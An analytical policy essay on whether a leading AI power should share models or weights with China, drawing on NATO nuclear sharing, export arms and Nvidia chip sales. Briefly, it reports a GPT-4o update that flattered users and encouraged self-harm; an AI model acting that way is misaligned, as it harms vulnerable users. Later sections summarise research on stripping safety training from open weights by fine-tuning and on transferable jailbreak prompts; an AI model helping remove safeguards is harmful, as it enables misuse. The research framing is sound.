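Sharing was supposed to make allies less interested in having their own bombs, and West Germany is the main evidence that it worked. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear weapons, but only on its own territory. In 1957 and 1958 its defence minister discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until President Charles de Gaulle ended the talks. West Germany then became the keenest supporter of an American plan for a NATO fleet with multinational crews and nuclear missiles, which the United States dropped in the mid-1960s. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969, ratified it in 1975 and has never built a bomb.

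West German units had been training with American weapons since about 1960, yet Bonn kept asking for more. Its demands eased after December 1966, when NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group with a permanent West German seat. This suggests that a voice in planning did more to satisfy Bonn than the bombs at the bases. But in the same years, the United States pressed Bonn hard to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a new West German government wanted better relations with Moscow. Hundreds of thousands of American troops also protected West Germany from the Soviet army throughout. Any of these might have been enough to ease Bonn's demands, and we can't know what would have happened without the shared bombs. Sharing probably helped, but I think the American guarantee mattered most.

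France, by contrast, built its own nuclear weapons while also using the shared American ones, much as China and Europe later did with satellite navigation. It began secret work towards a bomb in 1954, three years before NATO agreed on its stockpile, and tested one in February 1960. De Gaulle would not accept American nuclear weapons on French soil without French control over them, so the United States moved its nuclear-capable aircraft to other countries. French units stationed in West Germany still trained with American warheads until 1966, when France left NATO's military command.

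South Korea is a further reason for doubt. It started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, while American nuclear weapons were still on its territory, and stopped under American pressure. In a poll released in February 2022, 71 per cent of South Koreans favoured a national nuclear arsenal, compared with 56 per cent who favoured the return of American weapons.

China's position in AI is closer to France's position in nuclear weapons than to West Germany's, because China has its own laboratories and models and has long disliked depending on Washington. The West German result is therefore a poor guide to how China would respond to a hosted model, though the French case doesn't prove that such a model would fail to secure restraint.

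### A bomb in a vault and a model in a rack

The first difference is that the NATO hosts were allies. A West German government that seized American bombs would have risked losing American military protection. China has no such protection to lose, so only the value of the agreement would deter it from a similar seizure. Bellovin names those allies as the original reason for the permissive action link (PAL). The United States thought it necessary to lock its weapons even against governments it had promised to defend, so the case for locks against a rival is stronger.

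Sharing model weights carries different stakes from sharing bombs mainly because weights can be copied. If Belgium took every bomb at Kleine Brogel, it would have perhaps fifteen, and Washington would know the number. A thief who stole a set of weights could run the model on as many machines as they could supply. Copying also makes withdrawal harder to verify. The United States cut its nuclear weapons in Europe from more than 7,000 in 1971 to 480 in 2000, and each one it flew home was gone from the host country. A leading AI power that took back a server could never be sure that the host had not kept a copy of the model.

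A bomb can also stay locked by its PAL for decades, because the code is needed only in a war. A model is useful only while it runs, so the machine must hold the decrypted weights every working day, in a building where the host's engineers can study it. But daily use also gives the leader leverage, because refusing to renew a key immediately affects the host's ministries, whereas an American refusal to release a bomb matters to Belgium only in a war.

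Finally, somebody would notice a stolen bomb, because the vaults have alarms and an American squadron lives beside them. Even a friendly host can become a security concern. After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut off mains electricity to Incirlik air base for days and arrested its Turkish commander. The bombs stayed in their vaults, and American officials could confirm this. The Pentagon later reviewed plans to remove them, according to press reports. If engineers had copied a model's weights during the outage, counting the machines afterwards would not have revealed it.

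### Which practices would carry over

Posting the owner's staff at the site still makes sense for a model. They could watch the machines, check the seals and refuse entry. But as 1960 showed, the number of guards matters less than whether they can resist pressure to loosen controls for the sake of speed. If a late key renewal shut down a customs service for a day and the ministry complained, the easy fix would be to give the local engineers a key that lasts a year. After a few such fixes, the leader's control would be as fictional as American custody of the bombs on the runways. Inspectors who don't answer to the company or ministry running the service would be more likely to report this, as the congressmen did.

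A lock that needs the owner's code can also be applied to models. It should block casual misuse and actions by local staff, and the code should stay with someone far enough from the machine to refuse. But as Wiesner saw, such a lock only delays a state that can work on the hardware in private. That delay is useful for a bomb because the owner may get the weapon back, but for a model it is useful only if it lasts until the weights are no longer worth stealing.

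Joint planning is the practice most worth adapting and the hardest to transfer from allies to rivals. Each year NATO rehearses nuclear missions in an exercise called Steadfast Noon, which in 2022 involved fourteen countries and up to sixty aircraft. Officers from countries that own no nuclear weapons learn how the alliance would use them and get a chance to object. An American–Chinese committee could do some of this for a hosted model by agreeing in advance which uses to allow, what would justify a shutdown and how much warning the other side would get. That would make a cut-off less arbitrary than the one in June 2026. But West Germany accepted a role in planning instead of owning nuclear weapons partly because it expected its allies to fight for it, and a committee cannot give China that assurance.

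## Is an older or weakened model a useful offer?

A leader that is afraid to share its best model could offer an earlier generation instead, such as the general-purpose model its companies were selling a year ago. It could also offer a current model with some abilities removed, so that it still drafts laws and writes software well but won't help anyone break into a network. Or it could offer a narrow model for one field, such as one that reads medical scans or repairs faulty code. The recipient would compare any of these with what it already has, and exporters of weapons and chips have sometimes misjudged that comparison.

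### Export tanks and export fighters

The Soviet Union routinely exported weaker versions of its tanks. The exported T-72M lacked the composite turret armour of the Soviet army's T-72A, and foreign buyers often got older sights and poorer ammunition too. This kept the best Soviet armour away from Western engineers who might get hold of an exported tank. Moscow still had plenty of customers, because few other suppliers would sell them modern tanks in such numbers.

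In February 1991 American forces destroyed many Iraqi T-72s and lost very few tanks of their own. Better training, thermal sights and control of the air explain much of that result, so it is little evidence of how much the missing armour mattered. But the defeat damaged the tank's reputation and gave later buyers a reason to ask what Moscow had left out.

The United States had less success with weakened fighters. President Jimmy Carter restricted exports of front-line weapons in 1977, and in 1980 his administration encouraged companies to develop an export fighter less capable than the US Air Force's newest. General Dynamics made the F-16/79 by putting an older engine in its F-16. Northrop spent about $1.2 billion, mostly its own money, developing the F-20 from its cheaper F-5.

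The F-20 was a good aircraft with a modern radar, but the Reagan administration soon allowed countries such as Pakistan, South Korea and Venezuela to buy the standard F-16. Singapore had planned to buy the F-16/79 but switched to the standard F-16. Neither the F-20 nor the F-16/79 entered service with any air force, and Northrop gave up on the F-20 in 1986.

Buyers also had reason to prefer the F-16 because the US Air Force flew it for thousands of hours every month, so buyers could expect spare parts and improvements for decades. A government that accepted an AI model made only for export would have less reason to expect the provider to keep fixing it.

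### Nvidia's H20

The United States has already tried selling weakened AI chips to China. It first restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the United States tightened the rules a year later, partly to stop companies such as Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, from designing products just below the limits. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits.

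The H20 had about a seventh of the peak computing speed of the H100, one of Nvidia's best chips at the time, but its memory was slightly faster. Computing speed matters most in training, while memory often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model. Once developers began to use models that reason at length before answering, running models took up more of their computing power, and the H20 became more useful than the people who wrote the limits had probably expected. A leader that removes abilities from a model would also have to guess which ones will matter in two years.

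In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it signalled that it would allow sales. Trump then offered to permit them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* that by late August the government had not put that share into a regulation, and that Nvidia had warned investors that any request for it might lead to lawsuits.

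By then Beijing had raised its own objections. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and it claimed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied building in any backdoors. Chinese officials nevertheless pressed local companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying the chip.

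Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales might reach $5 billion in the quarter to October 2025 if political problems eased, but they came to about $50 million. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia said large orders had never arrived and blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. The two causes are hard to separate because Beijing was discouraging purchases while Chinese chips were improving.

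### The H200 and the chips in Hong Kong

The next offer, in December 2025, was much better. Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) describes a cap on sales to China at half the volume of US sales. Each shipment also had to pass a test by an independent laboratory. The government collected its share through a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

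Chinese officials were reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the chips during that detour through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, most of them up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Chinese firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to a Reuters source cited in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

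The first H200 deliveries came in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Beijing's permission, and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

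Chinese companies wanted the chips. CNA reports that the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than six million yuan, or about $900,000. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complied with the export rules, so a reduced product can attract buyers when computing power is scarce. But the companies would benefit from American chips, while the government worried about depending on them. An offer to share a model between states would have to satisfy the government.

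Supply then stopped from the American side too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a board investigation. Five days later Kress, his temporary replacement, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no public reason. Huang returned to his job within days, at Trump's urging.

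Washington had not changed its policy. Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions on older chips were needed and that he expected the H200 to remain the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get. The day before, a congressional committee had published the licensing record up to May. According to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, though an approval did not mean a completed sale.

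Huang still argues that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology, while a ban would help Chinese rivals such as Huawei. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this dependence will never develop. He wrote in January that China will build its own chip industry whatever happens, and that American chips only help it in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. Beijing's behaviour supports Amodei's view of its intentions, but it also limits the help he fears, because chips sitting in a Hong Kong warehouse can't be used to train models.

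### When an older model is worth having

The value of an older model depends on two lags. Suppose the model on offer is g months behind the leader's best, and the best model the recipient already has is r months behind. The offer improves the recipient's position only if

g < r

and the improvement is r − g months. If the leader hands over the weights, the recipient's lag falls from r to g, so the leader's lead shrinks by the same r − g months. A weight transfer therefore can't be both generous to the recipient and harmless to the leader. With API access the recipient can use the better model without holding it, and the leader loses only what leaks through distillation.

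The recipient's gain is also temporary. If both sides keep developing at the same pace, the recipient's own models will match the transferred one after r − g months. For example, a state four months behind would match a three-month-old model in one month.

Having better models in secret doesn't make the leader's offer more attractive. If its laboratories are three months ahead of anything they have released, g and r both increase by three months and the difference between them stays the same. The leader can improve the offer only by sharing a newer model.

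### How wide the window is now

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index. The best score on the index has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. SCSP puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 on the index and Kimi K3, the open-weight Chinese model, at 158. At that rate of progress, the five-point gap is equivalent to 4.0 to 4.3 months. Epoch separately estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on Epoch's measurements of some of the same models.

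Other estimates differ widely. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June that the American lead was six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports both views and the objection that good benchmark scores don't solve China's shortage of computing power. After Mythos, some American officials put the gap as high as a year. The table shows the recipient's gain in months for three values of r.

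| Lag of the model on offer (g) | Recipient 4 months behind | Recipient 8 months behind | Recipient 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 months | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 months | No gain | 2 | 6 |
| 9 months | No gain | No gain | 3 |

At a lag of four months, a six-month-old model would be worse than what China already has, and a three-month-old model would be better by a little over one point on the index. The choice of benchmarks could easily produce a difference that small. To offer something that Chinese officials would notice, the leader would have to share a model close to its newest, which it least wants to give away.

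How old a model can be and still be useful to a rival also changes over time. By SCSP's approximate figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025, before the later comparison put it at five. At Epoch's growth rate, the last three gaps equal about two and a half, seven and a half, and four months. An agreement to share six-month-old models would have given China a modest benefit in November 2025 and none by the following summer.

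Negotiators could instead promise a model that is always a month ahead of the recipient's best. That would keep the offer useful but reward the wrong behaviour, because the recipient would get a better model each time it improved its own.

Delays could also make an offered model obsolete before it arrives. Eight months passed between Trump's announcement on the H200 and the first deliveries. If a transfer took that long, even the leader's newest model at the time of the announcement would arrive four months behind the recipient's own. Chips lose their value more slowly, so Chinese companies still wanted the H200 when it came.

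An older model would be more useful to China if China's lag grew. Saif Khan estimates that the lag is perhaps three to six months and could almost double without distillation, which would make it about six months to a year. If it were close to a year, a six-month-old model would be a substantial advance for China. Tighter limits on chips could also increase the lag, over a longer period.

The gap would widen fastest if the recipient stopped its own frontier development, since its best model would stay the same while the leader's improved. A state that began four months behind would be ten months behind after half a year, and a steady supply of six-month-old models would then beat anything it had. But a government deciding whether to stop would compare the offer with carrying on, which would keep it about four months behind. Accepting would therefore set it back two months, and the leader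 would have to make up for this with something else, such as money, security guarantees or the lower cost of not racing.

For rivals without strong laboratories, free Chinese models set much the same limit. Russia could download and run Kimi K3 if it had the chips, so it would gain little from a four-month-old American model even if its own developers were years behind.

### What the inequality leaves out

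A recipient might accept API access to a model no better than its own because the access comes with computing power. But that computing power is for inference, which Beijing seems to prefer to run on Chinese chips. According to a report in The Information cited by CNA, Chinese officials were willing to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference.

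The H200 also shows that a better product is not enough, since Beijing kept out most of the supply even though the chip could do things that Chinese chips couldn't. The recipient's gain has to outweigh the drawbacks of depending on a rival, including the risk of hidden features and sudden cut-offs. A one-month lead probably wouldn't be enough, but four months might be for some ministries. Nobody has measured how large a lead Beijing would require.

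### Removing dangerous abilities

A leader could try to avoid this trade-off by offering its newest model without the abilities it fears. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the finished model to forget or refuse certain things, or put filters around it. Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, is a commercial example of the last two methods.

Removal works best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few honest users need it. A model could probably give excellent tax advice without the details of how to make a particular nerve agent. But leaving those details out of the training data doesn't stop a user from pasting a technical paper into a request, and a model that reasons well about chemistry may be able to use it.

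Cybersecurity is harder because attack and defence use the same skill. A model that can analyse a program well enough to improve it can often find ways to break it. Fable 5's filters therefore block some legitimate work too, and a rival state repairing its networks would have the same problem.

Tests can show that a model is still able to design an attack, but they can't prove that the removal worked, because someone with more time or a better method may succeed where the testers failed. If a leader relied on such tests and sent a rival its newest model, the rival's engineers might keep trying for longer and find an ability that the testers missed.

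How long the removal lasts depends on who runs the model. A provider can maintain its filters through an API or, less reliably, in a hosted deployment. After a weight transfer, the recipient can discard the filters and may restore the removed abilities through further training. Removing abilities can make access safer, but it gives a leading power little reason to hand over weights it would otherwise keep.

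The recipient would need to know what the leader had removed. An office that discovered an unexplained weakness might suspect sabotage, particularly after the dispute over Fable 5's hidden restrictions on AI development. The leader could reduce that suspicion by publishing the list of blocked fields, but this would also show the recipient which abilities the leader considered most valuable.

### Do narrow models escape the problem?

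A narrow model still has to be better than the recipient's own, but only in one field. A country could be four months behind the leader in general ability but two years behind at interpreting a rare kind of scan. If the leader gave it the weights of a scan-reading model, the country would gain up to two years in that field, and the leader would lose an advantage that has little to do with military power. This is the strongest case for a reduced offer, because the recipient's gain hardly affects the leader's safety.

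Gaps in narrow fields can close quickly too. In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but withheld the weights for six months. By August, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had described their own version, which they said was about as accurate on several common types of molecule. Narrow models are likely to stay valuable longer when they depend on something the recipient can't easily reproduce, such as decades of records from patients with a rare disease. Even then, the recipient's general models may improve enough to replace them.

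Cyber defence looks like a more promising offer because China has asked for it. But the best American models may have a smaller advantage than commonly thought. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that Aisle, a security company, claimed its own AI tools did better than Mythos in several tests. Aisle has products to sell, so its claim needs independent checking. If the claim is right, a narrow American tool would be less valuable to Beijing, and Washington would give up less by sharing it.

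Even a narrow model built for defence can help an attacker. Suppose the leader supplied a tool that accepted a program and returned a repaired version with no explanation. An engineer could compare the two versions and work out the original flaw. That would do Americans no harm if the program was used only in a Chinese power station, but much of the world's software is shared, and the same flaw might exist in an American hospital.

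An agreement could require whoever found a flaw in shared software to tell its developers at once. That might conflict with Chinese rules, in force since September 2021, that require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. American agencies also sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. Each side would have to give up some opportunities to spy on the other.

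The leader could also keep its model and share only the software fixes it produces. American developers could use their best model to fix widely used open-source software, then publish the fixes for China and everyone else to install. China would get no model to distil, the leader could not take the fixes back, and they would stay useful long after the model that wrote them was out of date. This would not cover secret Chinese software, but Chinese engineers could read each open-source fix before installing it, since most are only a few lines long.

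## What follows once a rival holds the weights?

Once a rival holds the weights, it can run the model without the leader's help or permission, and the leader cannot reverse the transfer. If the leader shares only software fixes, it keeps the model to itself.

### Why nobody can take the copy back

Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, a modest speed for a modern drive. Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so a guard who checked the official servers afterwards would find nothing missing. Even without meaning to cheat, the recipient's engineers would probably back up the weights, as they would any important file.

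In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights, which were soon being downloaded more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases and concludes that nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

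*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back. Several of its authors work for Zhipu, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own GLM models. A transfer to one government would start with far fewer copies than a public release, but the leading power would likewise be unable to track them.

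If the agreement later broke down, the recipient might promise to delete the weights. Inspectors could test a particular machine by filling all its storage with random numbers and having the machine return all of them, which would leave no room for a hidden model. This test would not detect copies stored elsewhere, such as on a drive in a safe. Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium that leaves, but weights can be copied, so inspectors would have no fixed total to check against.

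A licence could forbid military use or passing the weights on, but somebody would have to enforce it. A Chinese court is unlikely to rule against the PLA on behalf of an American company. An international court needs both governments' consent to hear a case, and China rejected the 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

Technical evidence might help a little. Developers can build a hidden mark into the weights, and Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models share an origin. If a copy turned up in North Korea, such methods might show that it came from the one given to China. But the leader would first have to obtain that copy and then rely on trade or diplomatic penalties.

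The leader could also hold back part of the model. In a split deployment, the recipient runs some layers (the successive stages of the model's calculation) on its own machines, and the leader's servers run the rest. The leader could still end the service, so this is closer to hosted deployment than to a transfer. Split deployment is slow because the two sides must exchange data for every token. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and that researchers don't yet understand how much of a large model the leader would need to keep.

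### What the holder gains beyond use

A ministry with the weights can work in private and train the model further on its own secret records. The leader would never see or test the new version.

The recipient's developers could use the model as the starting point for their next one, which would save them much of the cost of early training. They would also learn its design, since running a model requires knowing the number and size of its layers. But the weights don't come with the training data or a record of failed experiments, so the developers would often see what worked without knowing how the leader found it.

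Distillation also becomes much easier. The recipient can see the token probabilities and full reasoning that providers now hide from API customers. It faces no rate limits or account bans, and needs only chip time to generate each answer. If the model is too big to run widely on the recipient's chips, the recipient's developers could distil it into a smaller one.

A shared model could also help the recipient attack the leader's other models. A company's models often share training data and methods, so a weakness in one may exist in another that the leader's own agencies use. Someone with the weights could search for such weaknesses for months without the provider seeing any of the failed attempts. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere showed that prompts they developed on open-weight models could also get past the safeguards of some closed ones. A leader could reduce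 this risk by giving its agencies a differently trained model, but this would be expensive.

### Llama in Chinese military research

Chinese military researchers have already adapted an American model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that a group including researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

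Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had no way to stop such use. The case is weak evidence of a military gain because the model was small and already outdated, 100,000 records is not many, and Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. It is better evidence about licences, because the researchers described their work in a public paper, which suggests that they didn't expect Meta's terms to cause them trouble.

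### What lasts and what fades

A copy of the weights gives the recipient a lead that fades as newer models appear, but the copy keeps its abilities. If it can translate intercepted radio messages in 2026, it will translate them just as well in 2036, and on cheaper chips. Likewise, a model that could help a trained biologist make a virus more infectious could still do so after five newer generations of models. The danger would fall only if other people improved their defences, for instance by developing better vaccines or repairing the software flaws that the model could find.

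### Further training can remove the safeguards

The holder can discard any outside filter, and further training can also remove the refusals that are part of the weights themselves.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, including five versions with added defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings of each. They scored answers to harmful requests from zero to one, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted only tampered versions that were still useful, meaning those that lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general ability. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective tampering.

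Developers often report that their defences withstand harmful training on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this fragility. It surveys fifteen defences and finds that each prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short burst of harmful training. The defender has to choose a defence before releasing the weights, and the attacker can then keep training for as long as it likes.

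To test longer training, the researchers applied six of the defences to four models and ran 72 attacks. In every attack, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the scale from zero to one. With one model and the fastest training setting, the defended versions ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmful answers rare on one model throughout, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it became less capable.

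A newer design called Patcher does better by training the model against longer simulated attacks. To save computing power, it reuses each one many times. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes its main tests, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After training on one harmful data set, the protected model gave harmful answers to 18 per cent of requests in a standard test, compared with 56 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. In the same test, two earlier defences did much worse than ordinary safety training and another did no better.

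With a different harmful data set, however, Patcher's figure was 71 per cent, against 76 per cent for ordinary safety training. A defence that depends so heavily on the attacker's choice of data would not delay a state for long, because the state could try many data sets and keep the best result.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the training documents, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as earlier defences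 had withstood.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, also doubt that filtering works equally well for every subject. It seems to work for whole fields of science but not for niche topics, and nobody knows whether it could separate offensive hacking from cyber defence.

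Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the main result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). A model's weights can take many mathematically equivalent forms, which give the same answers but respond differently to further training. Rosati and colleagues took O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models in different forms and trained them for 293 steps on a multiple-choice biology test, on which guessing would score 25 per cent.

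| Model | Correct on questions it trained on (%) | Correct on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, in a form that learns faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, in a form that learns more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering, but their figures support a more cautious conclusion. On new questions, the faster form closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, leaving the filtered model six points behind. Each figure averages only three runs, and 293 steps is a small fraction of the 10,000 in the original test. However, the slower unfiltered model, which was trained on all the dangerous material, did slightly worse on new questions than the ordinary filtered one. A model's slow progress in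 a short training run is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

None of these experiments involved a frontier model or an attacker with a state's resources. A government with biological laboratories already has the material a developer would filter out, and could add it through training or in the prompt. Filtering might do more good if the weights later leaked to a criminal group without experts. But Tse and colleagues point out that one person can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered version to many others, so the group might not need to do the work itself.

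### Chips are the strongest remaining lever

The recipient needs chips to run the model, and the United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Until recently, Chinese companies could apparently get round this legally by renting chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, says a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will keep companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

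The BIS rule on remote access limits the computing power that a foreign data centre can supply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes. Above that limit, the centre's advanced chips need a licence, even if they are already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for these customers.

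A government could do a great deal with 750 chips, but an economy would need far more. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so 750 could run 46 copies. Assuming each copy produced 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, together they would produce about 20 billion tokens a day. That is four million answers of 5,000 tokens each, twice what the imaginary government of 100,000 officials would need. If 200 million workers each sent twenty requests a day, serving them would take about 750,000 chips.

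Companies might also find the limit easier to avoid when running models than when training them. It applies to a single data centre, or to linked centres that share computing resources or workloads. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to work closely together, but copies of a finished model can run separately. A Chinese company might therefore spread its copies across unconnected centres and stay under the limit at each, unless regulators decided that the centres were sharing a workload.

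The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

The remote-access rule does not cover chips inside China, although older export controls limit how many get there. China is seriously short of chips. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion, according to figures that Cheung and Wang cite. A senior engineer at Zhipu told them that publishing China's largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a threatening scale.

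A chip shortage is much less reassuring when the Chinese state holds the weights, because the state could give its army and intelligence agencies first use of whatever chips it had. The shortage would limit how many factories and offices could use the model and how quickly Chinese developers could train a successor, but it wouldn't keep the model from the users who worry Washington most.

### Updates and support

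Refusing updates and technical support would hurt a small country more than China. If a transferred model had a serious flaw, a government with few engineers might have to wait for the leading power to fix it, whereas Chinese developers could probably fix it themselves.

The next model would be a stronger incentive, especially if China had stopped training its own. The leader could promise a newer version each year and withhold it if an inspection went badly, though China might respond by resuming training.

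### What American law now requires

The United States briefly had an export control designed for model weights. In January 2025 BIS began to require a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The control covered models that had taken at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, and BIS did not think any existing model met its criteria. Published weights were exempt, so a company could have published a model's weights without a licence but would have needed one to send them privately to a foreign ministry.

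Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the new rules. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But the control on weights stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

No American export control now applies specifically to model weights, but other rules could still apply to a company that wanted to send them to Beijing. The Commerce Department can order a company to get a licence, as it did in an unpublished letter in June 2026, which Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* describes. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that Washington had no legal tool for controlling weights. That seems right for published weights but too strong for closed ones, although the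 legal basis for letters like the June one is doubtful.

These rules restrain companies much more than they would a president who wanted to make the offer, since his own Commerce Department could issue the licence. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to stop him.

### China may restrict its own models

Chinese officials are considering limits of their own. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting their most advanced models. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. In May, Chen Bing, an academic at Nankai University, had proposed that developers of basic models should only have to file paperwork, while frontier models would face a security review and export controls. Under this proposal, developers would publish the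 most sensitive technology only in limited ways, or not at all.

None of this had become law by August. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, about three weeks after the Reuters report. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that if China restricts its models, the United States should spread its own as widely as possible. He makes an exception for hostile governments, so his argument gives little support to a transfer to Beijing.

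Chinese restrictions would also affect what Washington should bargain for. If Beijing is going to stop publishing its most powerful weights for its own reasons, the United States would not need to give anything up to get it to stop.

### The case for a gift that nobody can withdraw

A weight transfer would be valuable to a rival because the leader would lose control of the model. Suppose China was four months behind when it stopped frontier training in return for American models, and the agreement collapsed two years later. If China had only API access, it could lose the American models the same day and have to return to its own, which would by then be 28 months behind. If it had a hosted model, it might be able to use it until the key expired. But if it held American weights that were six months behind the leader's best, it could keep using them and resume training from them.

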